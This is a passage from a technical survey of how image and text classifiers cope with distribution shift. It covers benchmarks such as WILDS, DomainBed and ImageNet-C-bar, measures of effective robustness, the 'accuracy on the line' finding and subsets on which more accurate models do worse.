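| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

ERM also had the best score on the other five datasets, although CORAL and IRM were not tried on wheat-head detection because they do not adapt easily to drawing bounding boxes. CORAL's lead on iWildCam is small. The one clear success is on CivilComments, and simple reweighting explains most of it. Group DRO reached 70.0%, compared with 69.2% for giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight. The versions of CORAL and IRM in this test also rebalance the groups, and their penalties added little.

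On several datasets, the best $\lambda$ was the smallest value tried, which suggests that the penalties hurt performance more than they helped. Penalties can do this by keeping a model from fitting its training data. On the molecule dataset, ERM reached an average precision of 36.1 on the training data, but CORAL reached only 20.0 and IRM 15.9, so these two models had learned little that could apply to new molecules.

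The comparison somewhat favors ERM, because the researchers tuned settings such as the learning rate for ERM and reused them for the other methods. Group DRO was also designed for subpopulation shift, and CORAL for cases where unlabeled test data are available. The results are therefore good evidence that these methods don't work well without further tuning, but weak evidence against the ideas behind them.

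### DomainBed and the choice of a model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had already reached a similar result in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, where they tuned the methods more evenly. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets. In one of them, PACS, a model is trained on three of four styles (photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested on the fourth. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random choices of settings for each of nine methods, including ERM, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

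ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains, and CORAL, the best of the other methods, averaged 67.2%. ERM beat the best published results on four of the datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning, and add that other methods might also improve with the same care. Earlier papers had often compared a new method with a weak version of ERM.

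One large exception to the averages is Colored MNIST, a synthetic set of digits whose color predicts the label differently in each domain. IRM scored 70.2% on it and ERM 58.5%, but IRM led only when the researchers chose its settings using data from the test domain. Without that data, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%.

This raises the question of how to choose a model when nobody has labels from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without an answer is incomplete, and they tested three:

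- **Training-domain validation** keeps back some examples from every training domain and picks the model that does best on them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** trains with each domain missing in turn, picks the settings that do best on the missing domains, and then retrains on all of them.
- **The oracle** picks using labeled data from the test domain. It shows how much a better choice could gain, but it isn't a fair way to compare methods.

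For ERM, these gave averages of 67.0%, 63.8% and 68.9%. Training-domain validation beat leaving out a domain by 3.2 points, but most of that gap comes from Colored MNIST, where the scores were 52.0% and 34.2%. On the other six datasets, the averages were 69.5% and 68.7%, which is a much weaker reason to prefer training-domain validation.

In WILDS, unlike in DomainBed, choosing a model by its OOD accuracy worked at least as well as choosing it by its ID accuracy. On Camelyon17, the model chosen by its accuracy at hospital 4 scored 70.3% at the test hospital, while the one chosen by ID accuracy scored 65.8%. The ID choice did better on familiar slides, at 98.7% instead of 93.2%, so its gap between familiar slides and the test hospital was 33 points rather than 23. On the other five datasets compared, the two rules did equally well or the OOD choice was about a point better. Koh and colleagues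 suggest that the results differ from DomainBed's partly because WILDS usually has many more domains, while DomainBed has a few that differ greatly from one another. If the domains are photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, accuracy on one held-out style is a poor guide to accuracy on another.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, make a theoretical case for holding out whole domains. They treat each domain as a random draw from a larger population of domains. With $n$ training domains and $m$ examples in each, they prove that with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

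$$L(f) \le \hat{L}(f) + 2\mathcal{R}_{mn} + 2\mathcal{R}_{n} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat{L}(f)$ is the model's loss on the training data and $L(f)$ is its expected loss on a new domain, both between 0 and 1. The $\mathcal{R}$ terms measure how flexible this kind of model is, meaning how well it could fit random labels.

Two of the terms depend on the number of domains but not on the number of examples in each, so collecting more data from the same hospitals does not shrink them. For $\delta = 0.05$, the last term alone is about 2.4 with Camelyon17's three training hospitals, which makes the guarantee meaningless because the loss can't exceed 1. With iWildCam's 243 training cameras, the term is about 0.26. Models can do much better than this worst-case guarantee, but the formula shows why a few large domains are a poor substitute for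 many small ones. It also assumes that domains are drawn at random, whereas Camelyon17's test hospital was chosen because its images looked unusual.

A model can overfit to its training domains as well as to its training examples. Li and colleagues conclude that models for new domains should be simpler than models for familiar ones. Validation on familiar domains can't detect this kind of overfitting, so they recommend ordinary empirical risk minimization, with model complexity tuned on held-out domains. They report supporting results from DomainBed experiments with simple linear models, whose complexity is easy to control. Their argument is strongest when there are enough domains to hold some out. With only three or four very different domains, accuracy on a held-out one is an unbiased but noisy estimate of accuracy on new domains.

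### Unlabeled data and knowledge of the task

Labeling data from a new domain usually costs more than collecting it, so researchers have also tried to use unlabeled data. Camelyon17 has 950 more slides without tumor outlines from the same five hospitals. In 2022, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues released WILDS 2.0, an extension that added unlabeled data to eight of the ten datasets. The methods they tested for using these data had limited success.

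Knowing what causes a shift can help more. Pathology researchers vary the colors of their training images to imitate different stains, and this closed the gap between hospitals on a dataset made from the same slides as Camelyon17. WILDS keeps such results on a separate leaderboard track because they don't show that a general method would work on a shift whose cause is unknown.

On the cell images in RxRx1, ERM gets 29.9% in the WILDS version, but the top teams in an earlier public competition were almost perfect on the same test batches. They had larger images with six color channels instead of three, used bigger networks and combined two views of each well. They also exploited the layout of the experiment. The lab had used almost every treatment exactly once per batch, always alongside the same 276 others, so a team could rule out answers it had already assigned to another well. Koh and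 colleagues ask researchers not to do this because it raises the score without making the model better at recognizing cells from a new batch.

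## Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

A model can score higher on a shifted test set simply because it is a better classifier in general. Taori and colleagues give the example of two hypothetical models. The first gets 80% of the ordinary test set right and 75% of the shifted one, while the second gets 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both sets, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

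Taori and colleagues call the first model more robust. But the size of the drop is a poor measure by itself because, as with relative mCE, inaccurate models have less accuracy to lose. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model's drop with the usual drop for models of the same ordinary accuracy.

### Effective and relative robustness

Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a standard model with ordinary accuracy $x$. The model's **effective robustness** is

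$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

To find $\beta$, researchers test many standard models on both sets and fit a line through the results. A straight line through the raw percentages would eventually give impossible answers. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, for example, gives −9% for a model with 10% ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore fit the line to the logarithm of the odds, called the logit:

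$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Suppose the fit gives $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 2$. The shift would then halve a standard model's odds of being right, and the two models from the start of the section would score as follows.

| | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Odds | Halved odds | Expected shifted accuracy (%) | Actual (%) | $\rho$ (points) |
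|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7 | 75 | +8.3 |
| Second model | 90 | 9 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 81.8 | 76 | −5.8 |

The first model does better than its ordinary accuracy predicts and the second does worse. A model that gives the same answer for every image scores almost zero on this measure, because with 1,000 equally common classes its accuracy is 0.1% on both sets and the line predicts 0.05%.

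Effective robustness does not tell a user which model to pick, since the second model is still a point more accurate on the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore add **relative robustness**, which compares a modified model $f'$ with the model $f$ it came from:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

If someone had made the first model by modifying the second, effective robustness would have risen by 14 points, but $\tau$ would be −1 and the model would have become worse on both test sets. A useful modification has to raise both effective robustness and $\tau$.

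### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, which took about a billion predictions. The models include 78 standard ones, 86 with some change meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet's training set. Only the standard models determined the baseline. The test conditions include 38 kinds of corruption, adversarial attacks and seven natural shifts.

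On ImageNetV2 the line fits the standard models almost perfectly, with an $r^2$ of 1.00. The $r^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. It is 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of video frames. A single line does not fit ImageNet-A, because the trend bends at ResNet-50.

Most of the robustness methods left models on or near the line for the natural shifts, even when they greatly improved accuracy on altered images. The main exceptions among accurate models had been trained on extra data.

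| Model | Extra training data | $\rho$ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images from 11,000 classes | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt | 1 billion Instagram images | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images collected by Google | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.2 |

These gains are small. On ImageNetV2, EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points, while a standard model with the same accuracy would lose 8.6. Extra data didn't always help, as the ResNet-101 result shows.

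When Taori and colleagues trained models on between half and one thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but the models stayed on the line, so their effective robustness did not change. Removing whole classes had the same effect. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) uses this result to rule out training set size as the reason for CLIP's high effective robustness. That leaves the content of the data as a likely explanation.

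In the video tests, some models showed effective robustness without relative robustness. These tests credit a model for a frame only if it also classifies the neighboring frames correctly, up to ten on either side. Models trained on adversarial images averaged 6.7 points above the line on one of the two video sets. But the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted test than an ordinary ResNet-50, so a user would have been better off with the ordinary network.

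### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to test how widely this pattern holds. Much of their work used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They scaled accuracy with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same effect as the logit.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
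|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| ImageNet, then iWildCam | New wildlife cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam only | New wildlife cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, methods as different as nearest neighbors, random forests and deep networks all fall on the same line relating ID accuracy to OOD accuracy. Training for longer, using more of the same data or changing the size of a network moves a model along the line but not off it. Older theory doesn't require such a regular relationship. It limits the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, so when they differ a lot, it allows almost any OOD accuracy.

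When a line closely fits the relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data, developers can predict the drop from ordinary accuracy, and improving ordinary accuracy will usually help. The drop can still be large. The line fits FMoW closely, yet the standard WILDS model gets only 32.3% of recent African images right.

In iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from those trained only on the wildlife photos. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles might teach a model to cope with new wildlife cameras. In FMoW, where every image is taken from above, pretraining raised accuracy without changing the line. For models without pretraining, iWildCam is a weak example of the pattern because the line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained.

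On Camelyon17, accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the test hospital show no clear linear relationship. Models with about 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals range from about 50% to 95% at the test hospital, and a wide spread remains even after averaging ten runs of each model. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation. Heavily altering the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

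Part of the reason may be that many patches come from the same slide. To test this, Miller and colleagues built CIFAR-10 sets from a few original images and many altered copies of each. OOD accuracy became more variable, and more so when the copies were in the test set than in the training set. This fits Camelyon17, whose test patches come from ten slides.

### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how such a line can arise. There are two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and each input is a list of $d$ numbers:

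$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The two classes are round clouds of points with centers at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, and its accuracy is

$$\text{acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma \|\theta\|}\right)$$

The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $a$, moves their centers by an amount $b$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiplies their spread by $c$. The new center is $\mu' = a\mu + b\Delta$ and the new spread is $\sigma' = c\sigma$. Substituting these into the accuracy formula gives

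$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}') = \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) + \frac{b}{c\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top \Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $a/c$, the same for every classifier. The second depends on the angle between the random direction and the classifier's weights. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so this term is tiny. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is no larger than

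$$\frac{b}{c\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

In Miller and colleagues' simulation, $d$ is 100,000 and the slope is 0.7, so a classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy gets about 87.5% after the shift.

The derivation also shows when classifiers can depart from the line. An opponent who knows the classifiers can choose $\Delta$ to align with their weights. Pretraining data may contain information about $\Delta$, which can lift a model above the line. Classifiers can also depart from the line if the shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size.

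Changes in the covariance of the images may explain why the linear relationship between ordinary and corrupted accuracy is weaker for some corruptions than for others. On CIFAR-10, $R^2$ is 0.990 for fog but only 0.44 for Gaussian noise. Ordinary images vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others. Gaussian noise adds the same amount of variation in every direction, so it does the most harm to models that rely on directions with little natural variation. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise with the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. This is good evidence for the explanation, but it comes from only one kind of corruption. The explanation also doesn't account for why fog, which changes the covariance too, leaves the linear relationship intact.

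### The baseline when training data differ

Effective robustness depends on a model's ordinary accuracy, but no single test set measures ordinary accuracy for models trained on different data. ImageNet's test images are in-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet but not for CLIP, which was trained on captioned web images.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues show in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) that the choice of test set for measuring ordinary accuracy can reverse which models look more robust. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned photographs from the YFCC collection. When the researchers predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models looked more robust, but the ImageNet models did when the prediction was based on accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

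The following invented figures show how this happens.

| Training data | ImageNet (%) | YFCC (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72 | 45 | 60 |
| YFCC | 66 | 55 | 60 |

Both models score 60% on ImageNetV2. The YFCC model does better than expected from its ImageNet accuracy, because it reaches 60% with lower ImageNet accuracy than the other model. The ImageNet model likewise does better than expected from its YFCC accuracy. Each model therefore looks more robust when the baseline uses data it did not train on.

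Shi and colleagues use both accuracies at once, which turns the line into a plane:

$$\text{logit}(\beta(x,y)) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

Here $x$ is accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ is accuracy on images from the other training source. That source has captions but no class labels, so its test images were labeled automatically by searching the captions for class names.

CLIP models trained on 15 million images from LAION, another web collection, averaged 6.0 points of effective robustness over four shifted test sets when measured against the single line, and zero when measured against the plane. The plane also fits much better where the training data matter most. On ImageNet-R, which includes drawings and sculptures, $R^2$ rose from 0.216 with the line to 0.982 with the plane.

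Some of this improvement is automatic, because Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to these models, and adding a variable to a fit always reduces its errors. Their tests on models not used in the fit are stronger evidence. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

The correction leaves CLIP's accuracy on drawings unchanged but changes the explanation for it from a special ability to handle shifts to training on similar images. This distinction matters to a researcher trying to find out which training method produces robustness, though someone choosing a model for use on drawings can ignore it.

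The method also requires test images from every model's training source, so it can't be used on models whose training data is secret. It assumes that the training sources are closer to one another than to the shifted test sets. This is reasonable when the sources are ImageNet and YFCC photographs and the shifted test set contains sketches, but harder to defend when one source is a web collection that already includes many sketches.

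### Benchmarks without a harmful cue

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) argues that benchmarks showing accuracy on the line don't contain the harmful changes in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test. Models that exploit spurious correlations most should do well on ID data and badly on OOD data. Accuracy on the line can therefore look like evidence that models rarely rely on such correlations, but the paper attributes it to the choice of test data.

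*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, gives the condition for a good test. The correlation between the cue and the label must either reverse in the test data or become weak enough relative to the noise.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a model can use two measurements, a genuine feature and a spurious cue. In the training data, each equals the label (1 or −1) plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A careful model uses only the genuine feature, and a greedy model adds the two together. The table shows how both models perform as the cue's average strength changes in the test data.

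| Strength of the cue | Careful model (%) | Greedy model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| 0.6 | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| 0.2 | 84.1 | 80.2 |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1 | 50.0 |

At a cue strength of 0.6, the greedy model loses five points but is still more accurate than the careful model on both ID and OOD data. A benchmark with this shift would show accuracy on the line and reward using the cue. The careful model is more accurate only when the cue's strength falls below about 0.41.

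This may help explain why the specialized methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested rarely beat ERM. If a cue still helps in the test domain, a method that removes it will lose accuracy. But this can't be the whole explanation, because specialized methods also failed to beat ERM on Camelyon17, which has no accuracy line.

Colored MNIST clearly meets the condition. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes its three domains as +90%, +80% and −90%, according to how color relates to the label. Color predicts the label well in the first two, but the relationship is reversed in the third, where standard methods do badly. When the researchers added a −80% domain, accuracy in the worst domain came much closer to the median, probably because the models could then learn that color was unreliable.

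Salaudeen and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most show accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the original distribution also tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted one. These datasets fail their test for separating robustness from ordinary accuracy. FMoW, with an $R^2$ of 0.984, is a clear example. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they did find a problem with spurious correlations in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. They recommend looking for natural events that disrupt old correlations, such as a pandemic, which can suddenly change which patients a hospital sees.

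A benchmark that misses the line isn't necessarily good, though. Their proof shows that the line disappears when the harmful change is present, but it can disappear for other reasons. Camelyon17's scatter may come partly from its small number of slides. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can together make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. Someone choosing a benchmark would still need evidence that a particular cue reverses or weakens.

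Whether "misspecified" is fair depends on the benchmark's purpose. A test in which spurious cues still help is the wrong one for comparing methods that remove them. But WILDS was designed to include shifts that resemble real deployments. If the cues usually keep working at new hospitals or in later years, a benchmark that shows this is accurate, and ERM's good score is justified.

A special test is most justified where a cue's failure would be dangerous, even if it is rare. Stanford HAI gives the example of chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show a tube that doctors inserted as treatment. A model that relies on the tube will do well at any hospital whose X-rays include treated patients. But it will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis, and its average accuracy may hardly change.

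### Subsets where better models do worse

A test set can contain both treated and untreated patients, so average accuracy may hide the effect of a harmful cue. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for looking for such cases in existing benchmarks.

They first train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data and record which OOD examples each one gets right. Let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if model $i$ is right about example $j$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $s_j$ be 1 if example $j$ is in the subset and 0 otherwise. Model $i$'s accuracy on a subset of size $S$ is

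$$\text{acc}^{s}_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j s_j Z_{ij}$$

OODSelect looks for the subset of that size with the lowest correlation between ID accuracy and subset accuracy across the models, after probit scaling. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the method lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, penalizes totals that differ from $S$, and improves the choice in small steps.

A search over so many examples could find a negative correlation by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by using one group of models to choose the subset and another to measure the correlation. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation below −0.3.

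| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest subset | Share of OOD examples | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS (photos from four datasets) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
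| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

The two Camelyon17 hospitals are probably not the ones that WILDS holds out, since they have many more patches.

The correlations change from positive to negative on the selected images. In Terra Incognita, the correlation is 0.89 over all the OOD photos and −0.77 over the 1,000 selected ones. The photos left out tend to resemble the training data, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight, while the selected ones include partly hidden animals and infrared images. In the chest X-ray task, where models decide whether an image shows any abnormality, the correlation is 0.86 overall and −0.60 over the 55,000 selected images.

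Better models can do worse on three-quarters of the images and still do better overall. Here is an invented example with two models.

| | Selected 75% of images | Other 25% | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with lower ID accuracy | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Model with higher ID accuracy | 70% | 80% | 72.5% |

The better model loses two points of accuracy on most images but gains 40 on the rest. A correlation measures how consistently accuracy on the subset falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, not how far it falls. A correlation of −0.60 could therefore reflect a serious loss or a trivial one, whatever the size of the subset.

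Several checks suggest that the subsets are not artifacts of the search. Random subsets keep the strong positive correlation. When Salaudeen and colleagues chose subsets with one family of networks and tested them with another, the correlations were weaker on the chest X-rays, but the conclusion was the same. They also tested the images that models most often got wrong and found correlations near zero, so the selected images are not simply the hardest ones.

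They take this last result as evidence against wrong labels as the cause, but it doesn't rule them out. On a mislabeled image, a good model is marked wrong for recognizing what the image shows, while a weaker model is sometimes marked right because it gives the wrong label by accident. Mislabeled images can therefore produce a negative correlation. The images that models most often get wrong are a poor check for this, because if nearly every model fails on them, there is little variation to correlate.

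A more basic objection is that nobody will deploy a model on a subset chosen so that good models score poorly on it. Using separate models for the final measurement shows that the pattern extends to new models, but because the images are still the ones the search selected, it doesn't show that new patients from the same hospital would follow the pattern. If a hospital's patients resemble the whole test set, accuracy on the whole set is still the right guide to which model will make fewer mistakes.

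Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a correlation can hold on average and still harm the people it doesn't fit. If occupation is linked to gender in both the training and the test data, a model that relies on the link will score well on both but make more mistakes about people in jobs that are unusual for their gender. This is a good reason to measure accuracy separately for such people, as CivilComments does for comments that mention particular identities.

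The argument is much stronger when the subset matches a group that someone can name. In the chest X-rays, 68% of images in the selected subset have the label "Pleural Other", for less common conditions of the lung lining, compared with 61% in the full set. That difference is too small for the label to explain what the selected images have in common. For three other datasets, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe how the selected images differed, and found the answers unreliable. One answer for VLCS, a set of everyday photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic".

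Vision-language models like CLIP, used without training on these datasets, did not show the reversal. Across five datasets, the correlation between their ID accuracy and their accuracy on the selected examples ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, so better models do not always do worse on the selected images. The reversal seems to depend on what models learn from a particular training set, which is consistent with a spurious cue causing it. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that vision-language models are immune to such cues. These models did not train specifically on either group of images, or may already have seen both, so the comparison is no longer between familiar and unfamiliar data for them.

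## Whether gains on listed corruptions carry over to other shifts

A method can follow ImageNet-C's rules and still train a model on images that look much like the test corruptions. The model's score would then overstate how well it handles corruptions outside the benchmark, and might be an even worse guide to how well it handles new photographs.

### Training on one corruption at a time

Taori and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 on corrupted ImageNet images, using a single type of corruption for most copies, and tested each copy on many types.

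| Corruption in training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Average accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 42.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 45.6 |
| Brightness | 75.3 | 43.9 |
| Contrast | 72.0 | 40.9 |
| Motion blur | 67.5 | 38.7 |
| Zoom blur | 61.3 | 33.3 |
| Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG | 72.7 | 51.8 |

Three of the five single-corruption networks in the table did worse on average than the ordinary one, even though the averages include the corruption that each network trained on. This is partly because they also lost accuracy on clean images. Taori and colleagues conclude that such networks are mostly robust only to their own corruption, with some exceptions, such as Ford and colleagues' finding that training on one kind of noise helped with another. Training on a mix of four corruptions worked much better, although that network had also seen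 more of the corruptions in the test.

### Measuring how close the training comes to the test

Methods such as AugMix train on randomly altered images, called augmentations, but leave out the 15 test corruptions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) show that this is not enough to keep training images from resembling the test corruptions. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images made by overlaying several altered copies of each picture. Geometric alterations, such as sliding the picture sideways, made the networks much better at handling motion blur, while color changes did not help. No network had trained on motion blur, but overlaid copies of a shifted picture look like a blur.

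To measure this kind of similarity, they used a network trained on ordinary images. Let $\hat{f}(x)$ be the values in its last hidden layer for image $x$. An alteration $t$ is then described by how far it moves those values on average:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\big]$$

Two alterations are similar if they move the values in nearly the same way, even if their code has nothing in common. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average to the closest of 100,000 augmentations $a$ drawn from the method:

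$$d = \min_{a}\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

They use the closest augmentation instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

Mintun and colleagues then trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple alterations. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, and was 0.90 for impulse noise. It was weak for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35), so distance does not predict error well for every corruption.

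A further experiment limited AugMix, which normally generates millions of augmentations, to a fixed list. With about 100 augmentations chosen for their closeness to the test corruptions, it performed better than the full method by around one percentage point. Choosing the most distant ones instead made performance about five points worse.

### ImageNet-C-bar

If closeness to the test explains much of the gain, the gain should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built such a test, ImageNet-C-bar, from 30 new corruptions based on image filters and noise patterns found online. They assembled 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions, keeping only sets on which an ordinary network's error was within one point of its error on ImageNet-C. They then picked the ten corruptions that, on average, added most to a set's distance from ImageNet-C. These include checkerboards,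 sparkles, ripples of refracted light and several kinds of patterned noise. They fixed the selection procedure before seeing how any augmentation method performed, so they did not pick corruptions to make particular methods fail.

An ordinary ResNet-50 has an error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar. The table shows how far each method lowered those figures.

| Method | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (points) | Share that survived |
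|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Painted images | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, nearly ties with AugMix on ImageNet-C but hardly helps on ImageNet-C-bar. The methods that alter images in a wide variety of ways kept more of their gains. The figures for ANT and the two DeepAugment rows allow only a rougher comparison, because other researchers trained those networks with different settings.

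The gains that do carry over vary widely by corruption. Nearly half of AugMix's gain on ImageNet-C-bar comes from blue noise, a pattern of dark specks that resembles the impulse noise in ImageNet-C. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AugMix's gain falls to about three points, and AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian are level with ordinary training. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered error by 31 points on one kind of patterned noise but by only about two on inverse sparkles.

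The new corruptions are not simply harder than the original ones. Five networks that get their accuracy from other sources, such as a different architecture or a billion extra images, showed no consistent drop from ImageNet-C to ImageNet-C-bar, and three of them did better on ImageNet-C-bar.

Mintun and colleagues liken augmentations to a training set and corruptions to a test set. Both sets are tiny, so a method can easily overfit to the 15 listed corruptions. They recommend a separate test of dissimilar corruptions, and note that ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions are too similar to the main 15 to be that test.

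### Corruption scores and natural shifts

New corruptions are still applied by programs to old photographs, so they don't test whether robustness carries over to new photographs. Taori and colleagues tested this in their 204-model study by correlating effective robustness (accuracy beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts) on corrupted images with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Excluding the standard models, the correlation was 0.24, which means that effective robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The corresponding correlation for adversarial attacks was −0.05.

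Most models lay within two points of the line on ImageNetV2, so there was little variation to explain. The low correlation there therefore doesn't show whether corruption robustness would predict larger differences on another test set. The correlation was close to zero on ObjectNet but 0.61 and 0.52 on two sets of video frames, possibly because videos often contain motion blur and compression damage.

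An average over many corruptions can also hide a few that predict well. For ImageNetV2, the correlation was 0.56 for brightness and 0.55 for saturation, but close to zero for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. Suppose a score averages robustness to brightness and to noise, and the two are unrelated. If their correlations with natural robustness are $r_b$ and $r_n$, and their standard deviations across models are $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_n$, the average has a correlation of

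$$r = \frac{r_b\,\sigma_b + r_n\,\sigma_n}{\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_n^2}}$$

If $r_b = 0.56$, $r_n = 0$ and noise robustness varies twice as much as brightness robustness, $r$ is only 0.25. These spreads are invented, but many robust models were trained on noise, so their noise scores could well vary more than their brightness scores.

The sign of the correlation can depend on the corruption. On a test of whether models stay correct across neighboring video frames, the correlation was 0.80 for JPEG compression and −0.64 for fog.

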